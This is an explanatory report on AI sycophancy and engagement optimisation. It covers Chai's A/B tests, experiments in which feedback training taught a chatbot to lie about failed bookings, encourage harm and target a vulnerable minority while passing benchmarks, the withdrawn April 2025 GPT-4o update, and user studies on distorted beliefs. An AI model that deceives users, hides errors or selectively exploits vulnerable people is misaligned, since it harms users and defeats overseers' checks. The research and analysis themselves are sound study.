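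In a 30-day A/B test, the company assigned groups of new users to one of three scoring models or to none. The table shows changes relative to the group without a scoring model.

| What the scoring model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

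These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would otherwise be active on day 30, the combined model would raise that to about 13%. The model that produced the longest conversations did worst on retention. Avoiding replies that people rejected brought back more users but barely lengthened their chats, which supports the view that return visits are a better sign of satisfaction than time spent. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so the combined model's lead over the "no retry" model could be due to chance.

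Star ratings were less useful to the company. About 84% of them were the maximum of four stars, and scoring models based on ratings lengthened conversations by less than 10%.

The paper is an unfinished draft, with some numbers still written as X. It does not report whether users benefited, or show whether the winning replies were better written, more flattering or more romantic. A company using the method would have to check these things separately. The experiment does show that a company can raise retention substantially with a small extra model and its existing logs, without anyone deciding what a good reply is.

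### Training repeatedly on user feedback

Chai's method could only choose among replies the chatbot could already write. Training on feedback changes what a model writes, and when a company repeats the training, each round starts from the habits the last one rewarded. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the possible effects on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that had already undergone safety training.

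In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model decided how those users would rate the conversation. The researchers then trained the chatbot to produce more of what had earned a thumbs-up and less of what had earned a thumbs-down, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. They did this in four settings:

- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use or violence. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
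- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users chose the harmful option more often.
- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with the user's view, however extreme.

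The harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds, although in most settings the original model had shown almost none of it.

Most real users would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a group of users in which only 2% would. The chatbot learned to encourage drug use among those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It recognised them from background details, which in the main experiment suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result held when the details did not describe them as gullible.

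An invented example shows why so small a group can matter. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users reward encouragement. All 1,000 rate sound advice 0.7 on average, while the 20 rate encouragement 0.9 and the other 980 rate it 0.3. A chatbot that encourages everyone averages about 0.31, so training will not produce one. A chatbot that encourages only the 20 averages 0.704, slightly more than the 0.7 it would get by advising everyone well. A manager would hardly notice the difference. But encouragement raises the average rating from the 20 users from 0.7 to 0.9, and training can act on that increase because the other 980 still get sound advice.

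As a safeguard, the researchers mixed ordinary safety data into each training round, up to 75% of the total, but this reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead deceptively steered users away from making them, which the filter was worse at spotting.

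The models often scored about the same on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity as they had before training, so these standard tests gave little warning of harmful behaviour. The model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference at all, as the benchmarks did not contain the cues that triggered its behaviour. Adding safety data improved the scores even where the chatbot continued to encourage harm.

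No real people took part in the experiment, which would be expensive and ethically difficult to repeat with the public. The researchers instead instructed language models to approve of particular kinds of bad behaviour, so it is unsurprising that training produced that behaviour. Williams and colleagues accept that the advice setting is unrealistic, but argue that their conclusion requires only a small minority of real users to give such feedback. People can do so because they want validation, overlook later consequences or cannot see what the chatbot has done. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback led models to mislead human judges.

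This reply is strongest for the booking setting, because users cannot penalise an error that the chatbot conceals. It is weaker for therapy, because real people rate few of their conversations and nobody knows whether what they write would identify vulnerable users as clearly as the simulated backgrounds did. The experiment shows that training can produce a chatbot that finds and exploits such users if the feedback reveals which users are vulnerable, but not how often this happens in a real product.

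Williams and colleagues found similar increases in harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Shapira and colleagues' work on reward models supports the general mechanism by showing that training amplifies whatever the reward favours. Neither that work nor Yang and colleagues' comparison of training stages repeats the experiment with live users, so it is still unknown how strongly the mechanism applies to today's much larger models.

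### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a real product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since introducing it in ChatGPT in May 2024. For each update, OpenAI says it often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into a single model.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI found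 cases in which the chatbot's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI calls this an early assessment. Its explanation is consistent with how combined rewards work, but the company did not publish the weight given to each reward or compare the model with a copy trained without the ratings.

Before release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's sets of test questions, including those about behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its tone and style. OpenAI says that no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process included no test for sycophancy.

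OpenAI then had to decide whether a few experts' misgivings were reason enough to hold back a model that users liked. It released the model and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT began to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. In examples that Georgetown Law collected, it praised a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" and endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

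OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models earlier and announce even subtle updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback.

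Georgetown Law noted that, as of July 2025, OpenAI had described its fixes only in general terms and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. The company has since retired GPT-4o, so outsiders can no longer test it in ChatGPT.

### What the New York Times reported

In November 2025 the New York Times published an investigation that gives usage figures a larger role in the update than OpenAI's own account does. The claims below come from The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. OpenAI has not confirmed them in its published explanations.

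According to the newspaper, the share of users who returned each day or week became a key measure of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. In A/B tests, users came back most to a candidate that staff called "HH". The team responsible for the model's tone tried HH and warned that it was too sycophantic, but managers approved it because of the engagement figures. The version that OpenAI restored afterwards also had problems with sycophancy.

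The newspaper also reported that Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October, while users were not connecting enough emotionally with the new GPT-5. The newspaper identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases cannot show how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot.

OpenAI's account and the newspaper's agree that users preferred the new version, that some staff had doubts and that the company released it because of the users' response. They differ on what that response was. OpenAI writes that people "liked" the model and lists patterns of use among what its A/B tests generally measure, but does not say that return visits rose in this test. OpenAI also says that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, while the newspaper says that a team did. If the newspaper is right, a better sycophancy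 test would not have been enough, because managers already had the information and gave more weight to something else.

### A/B tests as a form of selection

When a company runs many A/B tests and keeps the winning versions, the tests shape the product the way a reward does, even though a single test only compares versions. Chai chooses among four replies, and choosing the version of ChatGPT that users return to most applies the same method to whole models.

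Suppose a team tests 40 small changes to a chatbot in a year. Ten make its answers more useful, ten less useful, ten more flattering and ten franker. Suppose more useful and more flattering answers both raise retention during a two-week test, while less useful and franker answers lower it. The team keeps the ten useful changes and the ten flattering ones, and rejects the rest, including every change that made the chatbot franker. It records twenty improvements, and the chatbot becomes steadily more flattering although nobody proposed that as a goal.

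If the company also rejects any change that raises a separate sycophancy score, only the ten useful changes pass. This rule stops the drift but does not reverse it, because the franker versions still score lower on retention. To adopt them, the company has to decide in advance how much short-term retention it will give up for a lower sycophancy score.

Selection of this kind influences a model less than training does, because picking one of four versions is a single choice, whereas reinforcement learning scores huge numbers of individual answers. But A/B test results can also determine which training methods a company keeps. If a new reward signal passes its test, the company may go on using it to train later models.

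The April update also shows the problem with using the same evidence for training and testing. OpenAI had added users' ratings to the reward, and its A/B tests also measured them. A good test result could therefore mean that training had made the model better at earning approval, but it could not show whether the model deserved that approval. A release test is more informative if it measures something that training did not target, such as users' unaided performance or the accuracy of their beliefs.

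### What an outside judge should ask to see

Regulators, and schools or hospitals choosing a chatbot, cannot tell from talking to a model what it was rewarded for, so they need records from the company. The most basic record lists the reward signals, their weights, and any changes since the previous version.

A signal with a small weight may still decide most comparisons if its scores vary widely while the others barely differ. The judge should therefore also ask how often removing each signal changes which answer wins. For user ratings, it would be better still to compare the model with a copy trained without them, although this costs more.

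The company can also run the test that Shapira and colleagues used, on questions that the judge supplies. For each question, it would write answers that agree with the user and answers that correct them, score them with the reward it uses in training, and report how often the agreeing answers score higher on each topic. The test can be run immediately, without users. The company should also include a sample of the example answers used in fine-tuning, given how much sycophancy Yang and colleagues found before preference training began.

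Testing a chatbot for selective behaviour is harder. A judge can send it the same coffee plan from a confident user and from one who seems lonely and dependent, then compare the advice. Williams and colleagues caution that a test may miss the problem unless its conversations resemble those used in training, which only the company has. So the judge should ask that an independent reader examine some of the conversations users rated most highly, with personal details removed. Results for small groups of users matter more than the average.

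Release records should cover every version the company tested, including those it rejected, and the measures and the thresholds it set beforehand. Georgetown Law has asked OpenAI for the thresholds, how the April update scored against earlier versions, who approved it, and any internal reports of sycophancy. The testers' written comments would also show whether anyone pointed out the problem before the launch.

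A judge should also ask for an example of a version that won its A/B test but that the company held back because of how it behaved. OpenAI has promised to hold back such versions. If a company has run many tests and has no example, it may be that none of its winning versions happened to behave badly, or the company may be choosing versions by their usage figures.

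## Testing whether agreement distorts users' reasoning

Training records can show that a company rewarded agreement, but not whether agreement harms users. A coffee seller, for example, may enjoy a chatbot's praise but discount it and check the budget anyway. To test for harm, researchers have to give some people an agreeable chatbot and others a franker one, then compare what the two groups believe afterwards.

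### How to run a fair comparison

Both chatbots should run on the same model, match in warmth and length, and differ only in how readily they agree. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave their chatbots identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style. One affirmed the user's views, and another presented several perspectives without taking sides. Two of their five studies added a third that questioned the user's views.

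The neutral chatbot matters because comparing only an agreeable chatbot with a critical one doesn't show which of them changed users' ratings. Suppose users of the agreeable chatbot rate their business plans 7 out of 10 afterwards, and users of the critical one rate theirs 4. Praise may have raised the first figure, or criticism may have lowered the second. If users of a neutral chatbot average 6.5, criticism caused most of the gap. A further group that chats about something unrelated shows how users would rate their plans without any advice.

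Researchers also need to check that the chatbots behaved as intended. They can count agreement and praise in the transcripts, and they can ask users how sycophantic the chatbot seemed. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) provides a validated questionnaire for this.

The trial should assign people at random and measure both what they believe afterwards and how much they liked the chatbot. Judging whether their beliefs are accurate requires a standard of truth, which is easy to find for arithmetic but hard for a quarrel between friends.

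### How often chatbots take the user's side

Quarrels are nevertheless where researchers have done some of the most detailed work. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March, first measured how often chatbots endorse what a user has done or plans to do. They tested 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on three sets of prompts:

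- The first set held 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, which people had already answered on Reddit or in advice columns. The human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher on average.
- The second held 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other members vote on whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts whose writers had lost the vote, so the human rate was 0%. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.
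- The third held 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47% of them.

Overall, the paper reports that models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. Its chart labels each model's bar with the difference from the human rate, which suggests that the increase is in percentage points. If so, models endorsed about 87% of actions in the requests for advice, compared with 39% for people.

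These rates leave out many answers because, for the first and third sets, Cheng and colleagues counted only those that explicitly approved or disapproved of the action. The typical model gave about 885 such answers to the 3,027 requests for advice and about 1,430 to the 6,560 harmful statements. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, other ways of counting produced the same pattern, and the tests ran between March and August 2025. The rates therefore do not describe the newest models.

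Reddit votes are an imperfect standard of truth because voters hear only one side of the story and apply their forum's norms. Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used paid online workers as the baseline, which makes it less likely that the finding depends on one forum's habits. But both groups could still make the same mistake about a marriage they haven't observed.

### What agreement did to people in a conflict

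Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects. (The preprint reported two of them, with 1,604 people.) In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum. Each person read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum that they were in the wrong. Half of the replies had a warm, human-like tone, and the rest sounded more like a machine. In the second experiment, 801 people read the machine-like replies, but some were told that a person had written them.

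In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Both versions ran on GPT-4o. Cheng and colleagues instructed one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. They checked that the sycophantic version endorsed actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots did.

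Afterwards, people rated on seven-point scales how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table compares people who received sycophantic replies with those who did not.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, two tones | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
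| Imagined conflict, two stated sources | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smaller in the live chat, where people knew the other person in the conflict and remembered details the chatbot didn't have. This is a reason to treat results from imagined conflicts as an upper estimate. Still, one point on a seven-point scale is a large change for a single conversation about a real conflict.

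Neither the tone nor the stated source significantly changed these judgements. People rated a reply more highly when they believed a human had written it, but a sycophantic reply influenced them just as much when they knew it came from an AI. Labelling a chatbot as an AI is therefore unlikely to protect its users from flattery.

Cheng and colleagues also looked for a cause and found that the sycophantic replies were much less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. As with selective evidence, a user who hears only half of the relevant considerations can feel more justified, even if every sentence is accurate.

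People preferred the sycophantic chatbot. In the live chat, they rated the quality of its answers 9% higher than that of the critical version's, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also had more trust in its competence and honesty. Many described it as "objective" or "fair", so they did not see its agreement as flattery.

These are stated intentions. Nobody observed whether the participants returned to the chatbot or apologised to anyone. The closest measure of behaviour was a message that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict but never sent. About 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault in the message, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one. The evidence on return visits from Chai and the April 2025 update to ChatGPT is more direct because it comes from people who were choosing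 how to spend their time.

The live experiment had no neutral chatbot, because users tended to read neutral answers as approval. The critical chatbot condemned people's behaviour whether or not they had done anything wrong, and no outside judge assessed the participants' real conflicts. Some participants may have been right to feel justified, in which case the critical chatbot misled them. The experiment shows that a chatbot's stance can change people's moral judgements, but not how much of the difference between the groups is error. The *Science* paper partly acknowledges this weakness.

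### Political attitudes

Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people that included some of the comparisons the conflict experiments lacked, reported in the preprint *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*.

In the first experiment, 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group's chatbot had instructions to validate their views on gun control, another's had instructions to challenge them, and a third's had no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated the design with GPT-5 and other political topics, such as abortion and immigration.

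*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These changes are small, but they followed a single brief conversation. The ordinary model did not make attitudes significantly more extreme.

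The result for the challenging chatbot is less certain. The preprint's abstract states that disagreeable chatbots reduced extremity, but Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, which appears to describe the same experiments, reports that they did not.

An extreme opinion may be true, and a good argument may make a person more certain. The results on self-perception are easier to interpret. People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves higher, relative to the average person, on traits such as intelligence and empathy, although a few minutes of talking about politics is very unlikely to have made them more intelligent.

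The third experiment separated two parts of sycophancy. Some chatbots supplied facts that supported or opposed the user's view, while others only validated or disagreed with the user. When the chatbots gave facts, the sycophantic version led to more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one. Iyer reports no difference in extremity between the two versions when they gave no facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

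This is the preprint's most useful finding for designers. If one-sided facts distort beliefs and validation produces the enjoyment, a chatbot could warmly acknowledge the user's concerns and still present the facts on both sides. The experiments did not test that combination, so it is unclear how much of the enjoyment would remain when users heard unwelcome facts. But the results give a reason to think a chatbot can be accurate without losing all of its appeal.

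### Searching for a hidden rule

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) comes closest of these studies to testing knowledge building, because its task has a correct answer, unlike political opinions and personal quarrels. The experiment adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. People see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule. Most guess something too narrow, such as "numbers that go up by 2", and then test it with examples that fit their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. These examples keep fitting the true rule too, so the guess seems right. In Batista and Griffiths's version, the true rule was that all three numbers must be even.

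Batista and Griffiths randomly assigned 557 people to five versions of a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.1. Everyone started with 2, 4, 6, then received new sequences from the chatbot in the second and third rounds. In each round they stated a rule and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100. All the examples were supposed to satisfy the true rule, but the versions differed in how they chose them:

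- The confirming version picked sequences that fitted the user's guess.
- The disconfirming version picked sequences that broke it, such as 2, 8, 14 for "numbers that go up by 2".
- The random version took sequences from a fixed list of random even numbers and ignored the guess.
- The default version had no instructions about which sequences to choose.
- The agreeable version had instructions to praise the user's thinking enthusiastically, but none about sequences.

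| Version | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Agreeable | 11.8% | not given |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

About 94% of the people who used the default chatbot ended with the wrong rule, yet their confidence rose on average, so their calibration got worse. People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often. Most of them still failed, but they appropriately became much less confident.

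Showing users a fair sample helped more than contradicting them. The difference between the disconfirming and confirming versions was too small to rule out chance, and the disconfirming version beat the default only narrowly, in a one-sided test. A sequence such as 2, 8, 14 shows that the gap need not be 2, but it still fits "even numbers in increasing order". A random sequence can disprove several wrong assumptions at once.

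Praise also seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples. Users of the agreeable version found the rule slightly more often than users of the default version, although Batista and Griffiths do not report a direct test of that difference. This fits the political experiments, where one-sided facts influenced attitudes more than validation did. Removing all the compliments from a chatbot could leave the more harmful part of sycophancy in place.

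The group that saw random sequences found the rule most often but also had the highest dropout rate. About 16% did not give a final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. Counting all of these dropouts as failures would lower the random group's success rate from 29.5% to about 25%, still well ahead of the other groups. The dropouts are a small sign that fair evidence can reduce engagement.

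The task took a typical participant about five minutes and paid $1.10, so participants had little reason to care about the answer. The random version also had an advantage that real chatbots lack, because Batista and Griffiths knew the rule and could draw examples from it. A chatbot helping someone judge a business plan has no known outcome to draw from, but it can still look for evidence without filtering it by what the user hopes to hear.

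### Why selected evidence makes people too certain

Selective evidence can mislead even a person who reasons perfectly, if that person does not know how the chatbot selected it. Wishful thinking by users is therefore not the only possible explanation for these results.

Suppose the coffee seller needs each customer to stay for a year, because twelve months at $5 would pay back the $60 in advertising. The seller is 60% sure that customers will stay that long. The chatbot then offers five true pieces of evidence in favour, such as a similar service whose subscribers stayed for 14 months. Assume that the pieces are independent, and that each is twice as likely to turn up if the seller is right as if the seller is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, multiplies the odds by 2 for each piece:

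Starting odds = 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5

Odds after five pieces = 1.5 × 2⁵ = 48

New belief = 48 / (48 + 1) ≈ 98%

The arithmetic is correct, and the seller should accept the result if the chatbot picked the evidence at random. But suppose the chatbot had found ten pieces of evidence, five in favour and five that each halve the odds, and mentioned only the favourable ones. With all ten included, the odds return to 1.5 and the seller should still be 60% sure, so the chatbot has made the seller far too confident using only true statements.

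Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result. Suppose users state a hypothesis at random in proportion to how strongly they believe it, and the chatbot generates evidence as if that hypothesis were true. Then the average belief across users does not move at all:

Average of p(h | old evidence, new evidence) = p(h | old evidence)

Individual users become steadily more certain as they see the evidence, but as a group they gain no knowledge. Of 100 coffee sellers who start out 60% sure that customers stay for a year, about 60 would eventually be almost certain that they do, and about 40 almost certain that they don't, regardless of how long customers actually stay.

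### A model of a long conversation with a sycophantic chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated what happens when such exchanges go on for a long time. Their model concerns a claim that is either true or false, such as "vaccines are safe". Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion about the claim. A user who is 70% sure that it is true says so 70% of the time.
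2. The chatbot privately collects two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot mentions one piece. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and may invent it.
4. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

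The chatbot answers sycophantically in some share of rounds and impartially in the rest, without trying to persuade the user of anything in particular. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Users began 50% sure of the false answer, and the researchers counted how many ever became at least 99% sure of it.

An impartial chatbot misled very few users. A chatbot that was always sycophantic and free to invent evidence misled half of them, because the conversation contained no information about the world and only amplified the user's first opinion. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% of rounds misled more users than an impartial one.

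A truthful but sycophantic chatbot did less damage, but still misled more users than an impartial one. In the model, each piece of evidence has a 40% chance of supporting the false opinion, so an impartial chatbot gives evidence for that opinion 40% of the time. The sycophantic chatbot chooses between two pieces. If the user voices the false opinion, it can give evidence for that opinion whenever at least one piece supports it, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). If the user voices the true opinion, it gives evidence for the false one only when both pieces support it, or 16% of the time.

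The user's belief therefore determines what evidence the chatbot shows. These figures imply that, if the chatbot is always sycophantic, a user who is less than about 71% sure of the false answer will still see mostly evidence for the truth. Above 71%, most of the evidence supports the false answer, and the user tends to drift further towards it. In this model, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 1.5, so three pieces in a row for the false answer would move an undecided user from 50% to 77% sure of it.

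Chandra and colleagues then warned users that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and these users tried to work out how often it was, as well as what was true. Far fewer of them became sure of the false answer, but the share who did was still higher than with an impartial chatbot when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10–50% of rounds. At higher levels, the sycophancy became obvious and users stopped relying on what the chatbot told them.

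The coffee seller's case shows how a warning can help without being enough. Suppose the warning leads the seller to believe that the chatbot picks favourable evidence on purpose half of the time and otherwise picks at random. Favourable evidence should then turn up about 83% of the time if the seller is right about customers and 67% if not, so each piece multiplies the odds that the seller is right by 1.25 instead of 2. After five pieces, the seller is 82% sure instead of 98%. But if the chatbot was in fact picking favourable evidence every time, the seller should still be only 60% sure.

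Making the chatbot truthful and also warning users did not remove the problem either. When the chatbot was sycophantic in at least 20% of rounds, users who had a truthful chatbot and were warned still became sure of the false answer more often than users of an impartial chatbot. Warned users were more vulnerable to selected facts than to invented ones, probably because selection is harder to detect.

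The simulations show that sycophancy can mislead rational people, but they don't measure how often it misleads real people. With 10,000 conversations per setting, even a tiny increase can be statistically significant, and Chandra and colleagues describe some of the remaining increases as small. The simulated users also hear only from the chatbot for 100 rounds, while the coffee seller can phone a competitor or count cancellations. But real people are less careful than the simulated users, so the simulations could also understate the effect. Chandra and colleagues cite studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's sycophancy became sceptical, while others did not mind it.

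### Experiments that found smaller effects

Evidence is mixed on whether sycophantic chatbots make people more certain than objective ones do. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with one of four chatbots, ranging from objective to strongly sycophantic. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the chatbots. The discussions averaged only 3.4 exchanges, so the chatbots had little time to influence people.

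The same users did feel less respected by the objective chatbot than by the most sycophantic one (average scores of 3.66 and 4.47), and they were less satisfied with it. A company that ran this trial would have found a clear commercial disadvantage to objectivity and no measurable benefit to users' calibration.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) studied choices instead of opinions, in tasks that included voting, choosing a partner and disclosing information. An ordinary chatbot supported what the user was already inclined to do in 62% of the considerations it raised. Even so, talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite inclinations closer together. In a version instructed to be more sycophantic, the supporting share rose to 77% and the moderating effect largely disappeared. On average, its users made much the same choices as people in the control group.

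So the more sycophantic chatbot failed to provide most of the benefit that people got from the ordinary one, but it did not push them further in the direction they already leaned. Whether this counts as harm depends on the comparison. A regulator who checks whether a product leaves people worse off than before might find nothing wrong, while a company that wants users to think better would see that it had given up most of the gain.

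The results for ordinary chatbots are also mixed. The default model in the number puzzle did as badly as one instructed to confirm the user's guess, but the default model in Rathje and colleagues' first experiment did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. In the puzzle, the user had no information except the examples they asked the chatbot for. In a political discussion, people already know many of the arguments, and the chatbot may volunteer some from the other side. Testing one chatbot on one task is therefore weak evidence of its effect in other settings.

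People's preference for agreement is the more consistent finding. Cheng and colleagues, Rathje and colleagues and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* all found that people rated the agreeable chatbot more favourably, although the three studies measured different effects on belief.

### Evidence from real use

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, which leaves open whether people get used to flattery or come to depend on it. Ibrahim and colleagues ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people, including one that followed a representative sample of Americans for three weeks. They conclude that sycophantic AI quickly provides emotional support and changes how people approach their closest relationships. As their title states, interaction with other people comes to feel more effortful and less satisfying. The three-week study suggests that the effects last beyond the first session, although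 it concerns relationships and not the accuracy of beliefs.

Some people have used chatbots for much longer and with much worse results. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Allan Brooks became convinced he had made a major mathematical discovery. Both men came to suspect the chatbot was flattering them but continued to spiral, as the model would predict for some warned users.

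The Human Line Project, which documents such episodes, had recorded almost 300 by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote their paper. A collection of cases cannot show how common the episodes are, because that requires samples of ordinary conversations, which companies hold.

Anthropic's study of personal guidance is one such sample. Even its 25% rate for conversations about relationships is well below the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found on the Reddit posts, but the two rates are not comparable because the Reddit set contains only people whom others had judged to be in the wrong, whereas many people who ask Claude about a relationship have done nothing wrong. Anthropic's figures also measure only what the chatbot wrote, not its effect on users.

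Other researchers look for disempowerment, in which conversations weaken a person's ability to form their own judgements or act on them. According to Particle.news, they describe the risk in any one chat as low but the total harm as potentially large. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. An effect that rare would be almost impossible to detect in an experiment with 800 participants, since on average fewer than one of them would be affected. Experiments of this size can measure small changes that affect many people, but a company has to search its own logs to find severe effects that are rare.

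### When agreement is warranted

A chatbot should sometimes agree, and a test that treats all agreement as a fault would score a chatbot higher for contradicting people who are right. A person who leaves a violent partner and wonders whether they overreacted needs support, and the coffee seller should be told when the repaired budget adds up.

Some published figures count justified corrections as sycophancy. Iyer describes *SycEval*, a 2025 evaluation by Fanous and colleagues, which found sycophantic behaviour in 58% of interactions about mathematics and medicine, including cases in which the chatbot rightly changed its answer after the user corrected it. Batista and Griffiths note that the models changed a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases. Chandra and colleagues use the same evaluation to estimate that current models answer sycophantically 50–70% of the time, which is probably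 too high for their purpose.

The set of 2,000 Reddit posts has a related limitation. Because every writer in it had lost the vote, a chatbot that tossed a coin would take the writer's side 50% of the time, almost exactly the models' average of 51%. A chatbot that condemned everyone would get a perfect score. A better test would add posts whose writers had won the vote and compare the two rates, as in these invented results:

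| Chatbot | Sides with users who are right | Sides with users who are wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Always disagrees | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Judges each case | 90% | 15% | 75 points |

Comparing how often a chatbot agrees with users who are right and with users who are wrong shows whether its agreement is evidence that a user is right. If it agrees with 90% of users who are right and 15% of those who are wrong, its agreement multiplies the odds that a user is right by 6. If it always agrees, its agreement leaves those odds unchanged, so a user who understood this would learn nothing from it.

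## Deciding how human the chatbot should seem

In the political experiments, one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation mainly made conversations enjoyable. Making a chatbot friendlier still has risks, though. Training for friendliness can change the facts a chatbot gives, and a human-like manner can make users attached to it even when its facts are right.

Several separate choices make a chatbot seem human. If the coffee seller returns after a week, the chatbot might:

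- show warmth, by sympathising about the long hours before turning to the budget
- claim feelings, such as excitement about the launch
- have a persona, such as Maya, who used to run a café
- remember the $60 advertising cost from last time
- speak aloud in an expressive voice
- send an unprompted message on Sunday evening to ask about sales
- answer the seller's goodbye with "Leaving already?"

A designer can accept some of these and refuse others, although most experiments change several at once.

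### Warmth and accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a warmer style changes what a model says. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 conversations with people. They told it to show empathy, offer reassurance, write like someone talking to "a trusted friend" and keep every fact unchanged. These instructions are printed in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on the warmer replies.

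The original and warm versions answered questions with known answers in four tasks. The originals got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task, and the warm versions did worse on every task.

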